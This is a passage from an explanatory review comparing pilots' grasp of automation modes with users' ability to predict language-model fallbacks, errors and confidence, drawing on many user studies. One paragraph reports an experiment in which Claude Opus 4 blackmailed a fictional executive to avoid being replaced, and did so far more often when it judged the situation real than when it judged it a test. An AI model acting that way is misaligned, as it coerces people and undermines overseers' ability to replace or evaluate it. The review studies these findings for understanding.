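| Flagged topic | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
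| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Some work on building advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |

A user who memorised this table would still have trouble predicting a switch, because the classifiers' boundaries are not public and harmless requests sometimes cross them. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, described the original checks on Fable 5 as "deliberately conservative". Anthropic warns that even routine security work on the Fable models will often lead to a fallback. The trigger may also be in a file or web page, so a user can cause a switch by asking an innocent question about a document they have not read.

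Other parts of the rule are easy to learn and useful. A user who switches back to the original model may trigger the same fallback again, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps. Users can also turn automatic switching off, in which case the product pauses and lets them edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. The model then changes only when the user chooses, but the pause interrupts their work.

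Developers who build their own products on Claude get a more detailed record, but have to set up the switching themselves. With the default fallback setting described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic chooses the replacement model according to the topic, and the response names the model that answered. If a filter stops an answer while the text is appearing on the screen, the second model can continue from the partial text, and a marker in the data shows where the model changed.

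After a fallback, Anthropic's servers keep a record for about an hour of which model took over, and can send later requests in the conversation straight to it. Those responses carry no fallback marker, since no model declined the requests. Software that checks only for the marker would miss that the weaker model is still answering, much as a crew that watches only for mode changes can miss a mode that has been active for some time. The developer has to check the model's name on every response and decide whether to show it to the user.

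Researchers who test models need the same information, or they may credit one model with another's answers. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's testing software, Inspect, records which model produced each output.

### A safeguard designed to be invisible

Anthropic originally planned to hide one of these interventions. The system card for Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quoted in June, said the company would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models. It would do this without notifying users, through methods that included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a less capable model took over such requests, but the system card said that Fable 5 would keep answering them itself, less effectively, and would not fall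 back to another model.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so most users would never have encountered it. Those who did would have found it almost impossible to diagnose. An engineer who got poor advice on training a model across many computers might reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the subject, and further experience would have strengthened that false belief.

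After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic said it had made the wrong trade-off, but a clear notice that helps an honest user learn where a filter's boundary lies still helps someone trying to evade the filter. Cockpit designers do not face this problem because they do not have to worry that pilots will try to defeat a mode.

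### Where the likeness ends

Even perfect disclosure would give a language-model user less than a mode annunciation gives a pilot. A cockpit mode fixes the target and the rule for reaching it (the control law), so a pilot who knows the mode and the settings can predict the flight path and recognise when the aircraft departs from it.

A product's settings only make some answers more likely than others. Together with the full input, they determine a probability for each possible answer. Degani and Heymann's test requires a pilot's model of the automation to predict the next state correctly every time. With ordinary random sampling, a user's model of a language model could get every probability right and still not predict the next answer.

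In OpenAI's comparison of its own models on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. If the older model made an error in 20 answers out of 100, the newer one would do so in about six. Choosing the newer model would clearly be worthwhile, but a user could not tell from its name which six answers were wrong. A single error-free answer would also reveal little about which model wrote it, because about 94% of the newer model's answers and 80% of the older model's would be error-free.

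Some settings let users make firm predictions. If every tool for reaching outside information is turned off, a product cannot look up this morning's news. It may still produce a plausible account of that news, so the user can predict that the answer won't come from a lookup, but can't predict what it will contain. These settings are the most like modes, and a short lesson could cover them.

Other conditions affect a model's behaviour but have no setting or label. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. No product display shows whether a model is treating a situation as real or as a test, so a user who tries a model on obvious test questions may misjudge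 how it behaves in real work.

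## How well people predict where a language model will fail

A user who knew every setting of a language-model product would still have to judge whether a particular answer was right. Pilots have a similar problem with rare mode transitions. Engineers can list those transitions and check them by computer, as Crow and colleagues did for part of the A320's logic, but nobody can make such a list for a language model.

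### Why nobody can list the failures

One reason a language model's failures are hard to predict is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test, so testers have to sample. If a user checks 100 randomly chosen questions of one kind and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), and the test wouldn't show which questions would go wrong.

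Testing a sample of questions works better when similar questions get similar results, but language models don't reliably give them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews experiments in which a model seems competent until someone changes the task slightly. Reordering the facts, adding irrelevant detail or using a logically equivalent wording can change the answer. Some models have given contradictory moral judgements when researchers reworded a question or asked it in another language. Models are also much worse than people at using the latest version of a fact when the text contains earlier versions. Even when the prompt is identical, the random draw of tokens can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

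The review is recent, but many of its examples come from older models. It reports that GPT-4 struggled with tests that are trivial for children, in which the model has to work out what other people believe. GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, could solve many of the standard tests but failed when researchers altered them. These examples suggest kinds of failure to test for, but they do not establish what a 2026 model gets wrong.

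Success on a hard task is also weak evidence about an easier one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% correct, against 67% for the average person, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problem. Researchers call such uneven ability a jagged frontier. That model is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux did not present their result as a measure of newer ones.

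### The human generalization function

Users cannot test everything either, so they extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. Let *b*(*x* | *f*) be a person's estimate of the probability that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, and let *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) be the estimate after the person has seen the model's answer to another question, *x′*. The change in belief is:

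Δ(*x* | *x′*, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

The researchers asked online participants for the initial estimate, showed them how an unnamed model had answered another question, and asked them to revise it. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), on subjects including law, literature and logic puzzles. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the early responses, then used it to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

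People's generalisations were fairly regular. On 492 held-out pairs, BERT predicted whether beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs gets a higher score than one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right had an AUC of 0.60.

Vafa and colleagues also showed how a more capable model can leave its users worse off. In their example, model A can only do arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B is good at all mathematics. Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind. The user gives A only the ten arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The user gives B all 30, and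 it gets the ten single-variable calculus questions wrong and the other 20 right. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the user is better off with A.

Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They used BERT to simulate people's beliefs about eight models, and scored how well those beliefs matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight (0.569) for a user willing to rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, but lowest (0.379) for a user who required 99% confidence. The much smaller Alpaca scored highest for that second user (0.392).

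At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the scores mean that the simulated people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions, and Alpaca about 61%. Such a gap is plausible, because a better model gives people more correct answers to generalise from. But a difference of about one percentage point, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, could easily be chance. The score also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes overall. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability did not make its mistakes easier to foresee.

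### Expecting a model to fail where a person would

People may generalise badly because they assume that what is hard for them is also hard for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by paying 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's success on the mathematics problems and another 222 to predict a random person's. Participants expected success to fall as the problems got harder for people, though about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. ChatGPT's actual success did not fall at all. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem also lowered participants' expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

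People made similar assumptions in other experiments. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

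Practice corrects some mistakes about where an AI will fail. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and showed them the result after each one. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which would solve 72% of an equal mix. Of 59 participants who saw the AI presented as a human-like chatbot, 55% settled on this policy, but 34% gave the AI every problem. Fewer did so when the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box".

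In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Half saw answers that a person who misunderstood the question might have given, and half saw stranger ones. When then offered a link to either the chatbot or articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so a strange error was a poor reason to reject it.

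A later experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The 577 participants saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

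Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. In their experiment, the number of boxes and arrows showed how difficult each diagram was, and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Similarly, everyone knows what a calculator can do, even though it is very unlike a person. Few patterns in a language model's errors are this easy to see. How strange an error is may also matter less than whether the AI made one at all. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), a study of a vision system, participants lowered their ratings by about 30 points when the AI missed a barely visible person, and by only about 12 points more when the person was easy to see.

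Bids in the diagram experiment also depended only weakly on how often the tool failed. A person who applied the observed success rate would have bid up to $0.45 after one failure in ten and up to $0.25 after five, but the average bids were $0.27 and $0.21. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted their own ability, but that would not fully explain why the bids differed so little between the two failure rates.

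### Confidence in answers and their actual accuracy

Most users believe they can judge a chatbot's individual answers, but experiments give less reason for confidence. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's responses, and 44.7% were quite or extremely confident.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was correct. Participants could read the model's explanation but could not see the probability the model had assigned to its answer. That probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who read ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly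 better than guessing.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models assigned their answers low probabilities, and the two models were right only 50% and 55% of the time. People used to better performance would naturally guess too high, but this does not explain why participants had such difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones.

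Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants believed an answer much more when the phrase expressed more certainty. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the phrase matched the model's hidden probability, participants' estimates were closer to the truth.

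But better estimates did not help participants choose better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions where they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Unlike a pilot, who can fly by hand after losing trust in the autopilot, a user who distrusts an answer about an unfamiliar subject needs another source.

Many products now also show some of the text that the model generates before its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text helps people who cannot solve a problem themselves. High school graduates judged answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in science and mathematics, half of them wrong. The researchers conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct.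 The shares of right and wrong answers that participants accepted, calculated from the published results, support only part of that conclusion:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

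The full reasoning text mostly made people accept more right answers. Arguments on both sides did more to make them reject wrong answers, but overall accuracy was the same, about 60%. Each group had only 25 people judging eight answers each, so differences of five or six points may be due to chance. It is clearer that people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown.

People may also stay just as confident when a model gets worse. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants used an AI assistant to answer questions about videos. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced the assistant for some participants with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% among those who had not watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence barely changed. Earlier rounds had given them good reason to trust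 the assistant, and nothing on the screen showed the change.

People sometimes trust their own answers more than a model's. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.21 out of 5 on average, and in the AI's answers at 3.41.

### Whether a model can announce its own limits

The closest equivalent of a mode annunciation for answer accuracy would be a warning that a particular answer is likely to be wrong. Users can ask the model how confident it is, but the reply is another output of the same model and can also be wrong.

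*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, but only 79% were. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic problems from a law school entrance exam, though all except the smallest model were underconfident on easier tests of science trivia and reading comprehension.

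The researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This varied the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The researchers took the correct probabilities from US government life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the correct figure was 9.6%. Their stated confidence was therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where a user would most need a warning.

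Some models did much better. Across all four ranges, the probabilities Gemini 2.5 Pro gave averaged 53.4%, and the correct value was 53.8%. Those from the older Claude Haiku 3 averaged 79.8%, and the correct value was 53.0%.

The way a user asks also affects how much confidence a model reports. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the confidence that models gave to each of four possible answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. They totalled between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to come from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own. A user who asks "Are you sure?" about an answer the model has just given should therefore expect a figure that is too high.

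A warning before the work starts would be more useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still gave higher estimates, on average, for tasks they could do than for tasks they could not, so the estimates were somewhat informative. Newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

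In another experiment, each model received nine job offers in sequence and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected gain from a job is 2*p* − 1 dollars. A model that estimates *p* at 0.8 would therefore calculate an expected gain of 60 cents, even if the true value is 0.5. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

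The models could see their earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet improved mainly by becoming more cautious, and did not get better at recognising which jobs it could do.

A progress report from a model partway through a long task is poor evidence that it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on about 500 real software problems, allowing up to 70 tool calls on each, and asked after every step for a new estimate of the chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, but they also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Models that generated reasoning text first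 made no better estimates than the rest.

In the first two experiments, the researchers turned off the models' reasoning text, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. They also did not compare the models with people on the same tasks. They cite an earlier study of trivia and drawings, which found that language models usually told their right answers from their wrong ones at least as well as people did.

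The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so their figures may not hold for the leading models of autumn 2026. *SciPredict*, a benchmark from April 2026, still found the problem when models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. Their stated confidence did not separate the right predictions from the wrong ones.

### Consistent errors and what could correct them

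*SciPredict* also offers some support for human judgement, since the models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated easier and more feasible to predict. *BRIDGE* (2026) relates a model's success to the time a task would take a person. The best models of 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks estimated to take people about 1.4 to 2.5 hours, and that length was doubling roughly every six months. A user could learn from this to check a model's work more carefully on long tasks.

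These results do not necessarily contradict the mathematics experiment, in which how hard people found a problem was no guide to whether the model would solve it. *BRIDGE* compares tasks of very different lengths, while school mathematics problems are all short. The mathematics experiment also used a much older model. Human difficulty may help predict a model's success across a wide range of tasks but not help a user choose between two similar questions.

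People generalise in regular ways, which is another reason for optimism. If BERT can predict when one answer will change someone's expectations of another, a product could warn users when they are about to draw a bad inference. Developers could also change the model instead of the user's expectations. Vafa and colleagues argue that the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably, which might favour a slightly less capable model with more predictable errors.

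How much a correction helps depends on the error. Someone who always overestimates a model's accuracy by 20 percentage points can learn to subtract 20. But the models in the study by Michael and colleagues were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from their stated confidence would make the estimates for easy questions worse. It would also leave AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. The participants who scored about 0.59 could have learned to be less confident on average without getting better at telling which answers were wrong. For that, they would have needed information about the particular question, such as the probability hidden from them or a source they could check.

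## Experiments in teaching people a language model's errors

In most experiments on predicting a model's errors, participants had to work out its weaknesses from the answers they happened to see. A teacher could instead tell them, for example, that the model often makes mistakes on problems that mix fractions with whole numbers. This would give users a reason to doubt some answers more than others, which a general warning to be careful does not.

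### From a model's mistakes to a lesson

Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, credit them with the first attempt at the whole process, which has four stages:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers, and sort the results into right and wrong.
2. Have a program find groups of questions on which the model often errs, and describe each group in words.
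3. Turn each description into a guideline, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and teach the guidelines with practice questions.
4. Test whether the users do better.

To find the groups, Mozannar and colleagues converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar questions close together, and used an algorithm to find clusters. A language model then described each cluster, and the program refined the description using questions that matched it but lay outside the cluster.

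After the lessons, people classified certain images more accurately with help from an image-recognition model. The lessons did not improve people's accuracy when they used GPT-3.5-turbo to help answer exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects.

Stringham and colleagues examined whether the failure occurred because GPT-3.5-turbo's errors had no pattern, because the program described the patterns badly, or because the final test missed what people had learned.

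### Which patterns are worth teaching

A useful pattern accounts for a good share of the model's errors, and the model errs often on the questions that fit it. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties separately. Let *W* be the questions the model gets wrong, *C* the questions it gets right, and *G* the questions that fit the pattern. With vertical bars for the number of questions in a set:

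coverage(*G*) = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*W*|

error ratio(*G*) = |*G* ∩ *W*| / |*G* ∩ *C*|

Coverage is the share of all errors that fall inside the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers inside the pattern divided by the number of right answers inside it.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A pattern fits 60 of the questions, or 6%, and the model gets 30 of those wrong. The pattern's coverage is 30/100, or 0.30, and its error ratio is 30/30, or 1.0. A user who learns the pattern should still expect mistakes elsewhere, because the other 940 questions contain 70 errors, or about one in 13.

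A pattern can score well on one measure and badly on the other. "Complex problem solving" might cover most of a model's errors but also include many questions the model gets right, so the warning would be too broad to act on. A pattern that fits three questions, two of which the model gets wrong, has an error ratio of 2 but covers only 2% of the errors in this example.

An error ratio of *r* corresponds to an error rate of *r*/(1 + *r*). Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, so the model gets at least one in three questions wrong. They add that a lower threshold may be right in a field such as medical diagnosis, where each error can do more harm.

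Neither measure accounts for what the user does instead of relying on the model. In the example, a user who avoids the model on all 60 questions loses 30 right answers along with 30 wrong ones. The total number of right answers rises from 900 to 918 if the user can answer 80% of those questions unaided, but falls to 885 if the user has to guess among four options. In general, avoiding the model helps only if the alternative is right more often than 1/(1 + *r*). At a ratio of 0.5, the user has to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

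The lesson in the 2023 experiment could have succeeded even though exam scores did not change. People may have recognised the questions on which GPT-3.5-turbo was weak but been unable to answer them themselves.

### How many errors fall into patterns

Stringham and colleagues checked whether teachable patterns existed by using labels that people had already given to the questions. Each of the 4,900 school mathematics problems in MathCAMPS is labeled with one of 49 curriculum standards, such as adding and subtracting fractions. Five standards passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, together covering 37.6% of its errors, but only one passed for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of its errors.

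Someone who had learned all five patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo would still have had no warning of about 62% of its errors. A GPT-4o user would have had only one pattern to learn, but no warning of about 89% of the errors. This suggests that there may be less to teach people about a better model, because its remaining errors are rarer and more scattered. Three Claude 3 models loosely fit this tendency, with four standards passing for Opus, the largest, and seven each for Sonnet and Haiku.

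The results depend on how the problems are labelled. Curriculum standards group problems by topic, but a model's errors might depend more on wording or irrelevant detail, in which case these labels would hide the pattern. Stringham and colleagues also excluded one standard with 0% accuracy as an outlier. A topic on which a model always fails would be the easiest to teach, provided the failure was real and not a scoring error.

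On the MMLU questions that Mozannar and colleagues had used, all five mathematics subjects passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, so a teacher could have told people not to use it for mathematics. Two health subjects also passed and accounted for 36.7% of the errors on health questions. The 2023 lessons therefore failed for some reason other than a lack of patterns in the model's errors.

All these models are old (GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024), so the percentages are weak evidence of what a leading model of autumn 2026 gets wrong. A pattern that people have been taught can also become obsolete when the model is updated, which is why Stringham and colleagues consider it essential to find patterns automatically.

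### Finding the patterns automatically

With known patterns to aim for, Stringham and colleagues could check how well a program recovered them. They compared four methods on seven combinations of model and question set. A language model scored the closest description of each known pattern from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed well with a person's. The averages below come from their published results:

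| Method | How it works | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Gives GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asks what they have in common | 3.6 | 2.9–4.5 |
| Mapper graphs | Links overlapping clusters of similar questions and merges those with many errors | 3.2 | 1.7–4.5 |
| D5 | Asks GPT-4o how the wrong answers differ from the right ones | 3.0 | 2.4–3.4 |
| IntegrAI | Uses the clustering method of Mozannar and colleagues | 2.9 | 2.4–3.1 |

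The mapper average leaves out GPT-4o, for which the researchers report no score. Adding the model's reasoning text to the programs' input helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Stringham and colleagues say that a description that scores 4 usually contains enough detail to teach, while one that scores 3 often omits something important. For example, IntegrAI's description of abstract algebra referred to complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning. It scored 3, but a student could hardly use it to tell abstract algebra from any other hard mathematics. Poor descriptions like this may have contributed to the failure in 2023.

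Asking GPT-4o directly scored best on average, but still below the level at which descriptions become reliable. The scores also probably overstate how well every method worked, because they give credit for finding the known patterns but take none away for adding false ones. A teacher working with a new model would not know which descriptions were false, and a false pattern could lead users to reject correct answers.

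### What users learned from the patterns

Stringham and colleagues then repeated the teaching experiment with a different measure. In the earlier experiment, participants answered exam questions with the model's help. This time, 20 participants looked at 20 questions and said for each one that they would use the model, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the 2023 experiment's descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

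Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average gain was 11 percentage points among those with graduate training in computer science and 20 points among the others. Such a large improvement would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0009), but the experiment had no control group, so some people might have done better the second time merely because they had seen the questions before. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends after online workers in a pilot gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task.

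The results for individual subjects show that the lesson also did harm:

| Subject of the question | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| No taught pattern applies | 0% | 63% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants had learned that the model usually did well on sociology, and Stringham and colleagues think many applied this to moral scenarios, which the lesson did not mention. Participants expected the model to fail on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and only three times after it. People may therefore apply a taught rule too broadly, much as they generalize too broadly from a model's answers. The lesson named every subject on which participants improved except business ethics.

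None of the taught patterns applied to five of the 20 questions. To answer these correctly, participants had to recognise that they had no guideline to use, which they could hardly have done before learning the guidelines. The score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. If they made up a quarter of the overall score, that rise alone would have added about 16 points to it. Much of the average gain may therefore have come from people learning when to answer "uncertain", which is a useful skill but different from predicting a model's errors.

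The experiment still supports the researchers' main argument about measurement, which is that a teacher needs to check separately whether people can tell when to use a model and whether they then get more answers right.

### Teaching how the system works

A lesson about errors covers only the kinds of task someone has tested. Structural knowledge could in principle also apply to untested kinds, as it applies to new situations for a pilot who knows why the panel altitude stops a descent. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites the research on pilots and tests whether such knowledge helps people supervise an AI writing assistant.

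The 48 participants knew little about such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including that a language model continues the text in the editor and that the program filters the model's suggestions before showing them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing a key brought up to five suggested continuations onto the screen, and two of these each contained one grammar or spelling mistake that the researchers had planted.

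People who watched the longer video did better on three questions about how the assistant worked internally, but worse on a simple question about whether it used AI, perhaps because they overlooked the word "not". They also tended to find the assistant easier to use, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

However, their letters contained more errors, as measured by the number of corrections per word that the checking program Grammarly suggested. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Rismani and colleagues report a one-sided test, although the difference was in the opposite direction from their prediction. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a *p*-value of about 0.025, so the difference is still statistically significant. Participants who had seen the structural explanation also accepted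 more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. In about 70% of random pairings of one person from each group, the person who had seen the explanation would have the higher rate.

The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they asked for suggestions, edited them or gave the assistant instructions. Raters also found no difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone. Rismani and colleagues suggest the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people trusted it too much. The mention of filtering could have contributed, since it might have sounded like a quality check.

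Their pilot study, with eight participants, had the opposite result. Of the suggestions accepted by the group that learned only how to use the assistant, 22% were flawed, compared with 11% for the group that also learned how it worked. Eight people are too few to settle the question, but the conflicting results are a reason not to rely heavily on one experiment with 48 people.

The two groups also differed in language background. About 67% of the participants who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that this difference explained the acceptance of flawed suggestions, but they do not report the same check for the number of corrections in the finished letters, where language background could matter most.

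The planted mistakes also made this a weak test of structural knowledge. The researchers had the language model rewrite good suggestions to include an error, so nothing in the explanation could have helped anyone predict the mistakes. Every participant noticed mistakes in the suggestions, and a good speller could find them without knowing anything about language models. An invented qualification or a false claim about the employer would have been a better test, because the explanation might have given people a reason to check for it.

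*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging effect when people acted out a model's training. In a tutorial lasting about 15 minutes, participants chose likely next words, imitated example answers to questions, and picked the response that a scoring program would reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to persuade each participant to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated purpose, or book a particular hotel.

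Among the 274 people in the analysis, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). In the control group, 32.4% agreed to pay the agent that had no good cause. If the overall odds ratio applied to that agent, the tutorial would have reduced this share to about 22%. Participants knew the payments were simulated and might have chosen differently with real money.

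Besides explaining training, the tutorial gave examples of stereotypes and manipulation and showed how a model can use emotional appeals, while the history video was a much looser match. Any of these lessons could have made people more resistant. Participants rated their own AI literacy higher after the tutorial, but people with higher ratings were no less likely to give in to the agent. The tutorial group also agreed less often to donate to the charity, so their resistance was not entirely selective.

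Fan's and Rismani's experiments used different explanations and tasks, so they do not show whether structural knowledge is good or bad in itself. One plausible reason their results differ is that Fan and colleagues taught people how the process can produce biased or manipulative text, which gave them something specific to watch for.

### Teaching habits for working with a model

A user can also learn what to do when an answer looks inadequate, without learning where a particular model fails. Pilots are similarly advised to check what the aircraft does after every selection. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught such habits in a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving prompts on other subjects.

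Two days later, they worked through six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The analysis compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not:

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
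| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Follow-up questions more than doubled, which was the clearest change. Workshop pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, as they should have. There was weaker evidence that pupils became better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, and a direct measure of that ability did not differ significantly between the groups. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop made pupils more likely to act on doubts they already had. Without it, they may have resembled pilots with inert knowledge, who do not use what they know when they need it.

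The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. Twenty-seven pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The benefit seen after two days may fade, and the final scores were still low even with a chatbot to help. Clerc and colleagues cite an earlier study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy did not reduce students' reliance on incorrect answers from ChatGPT.

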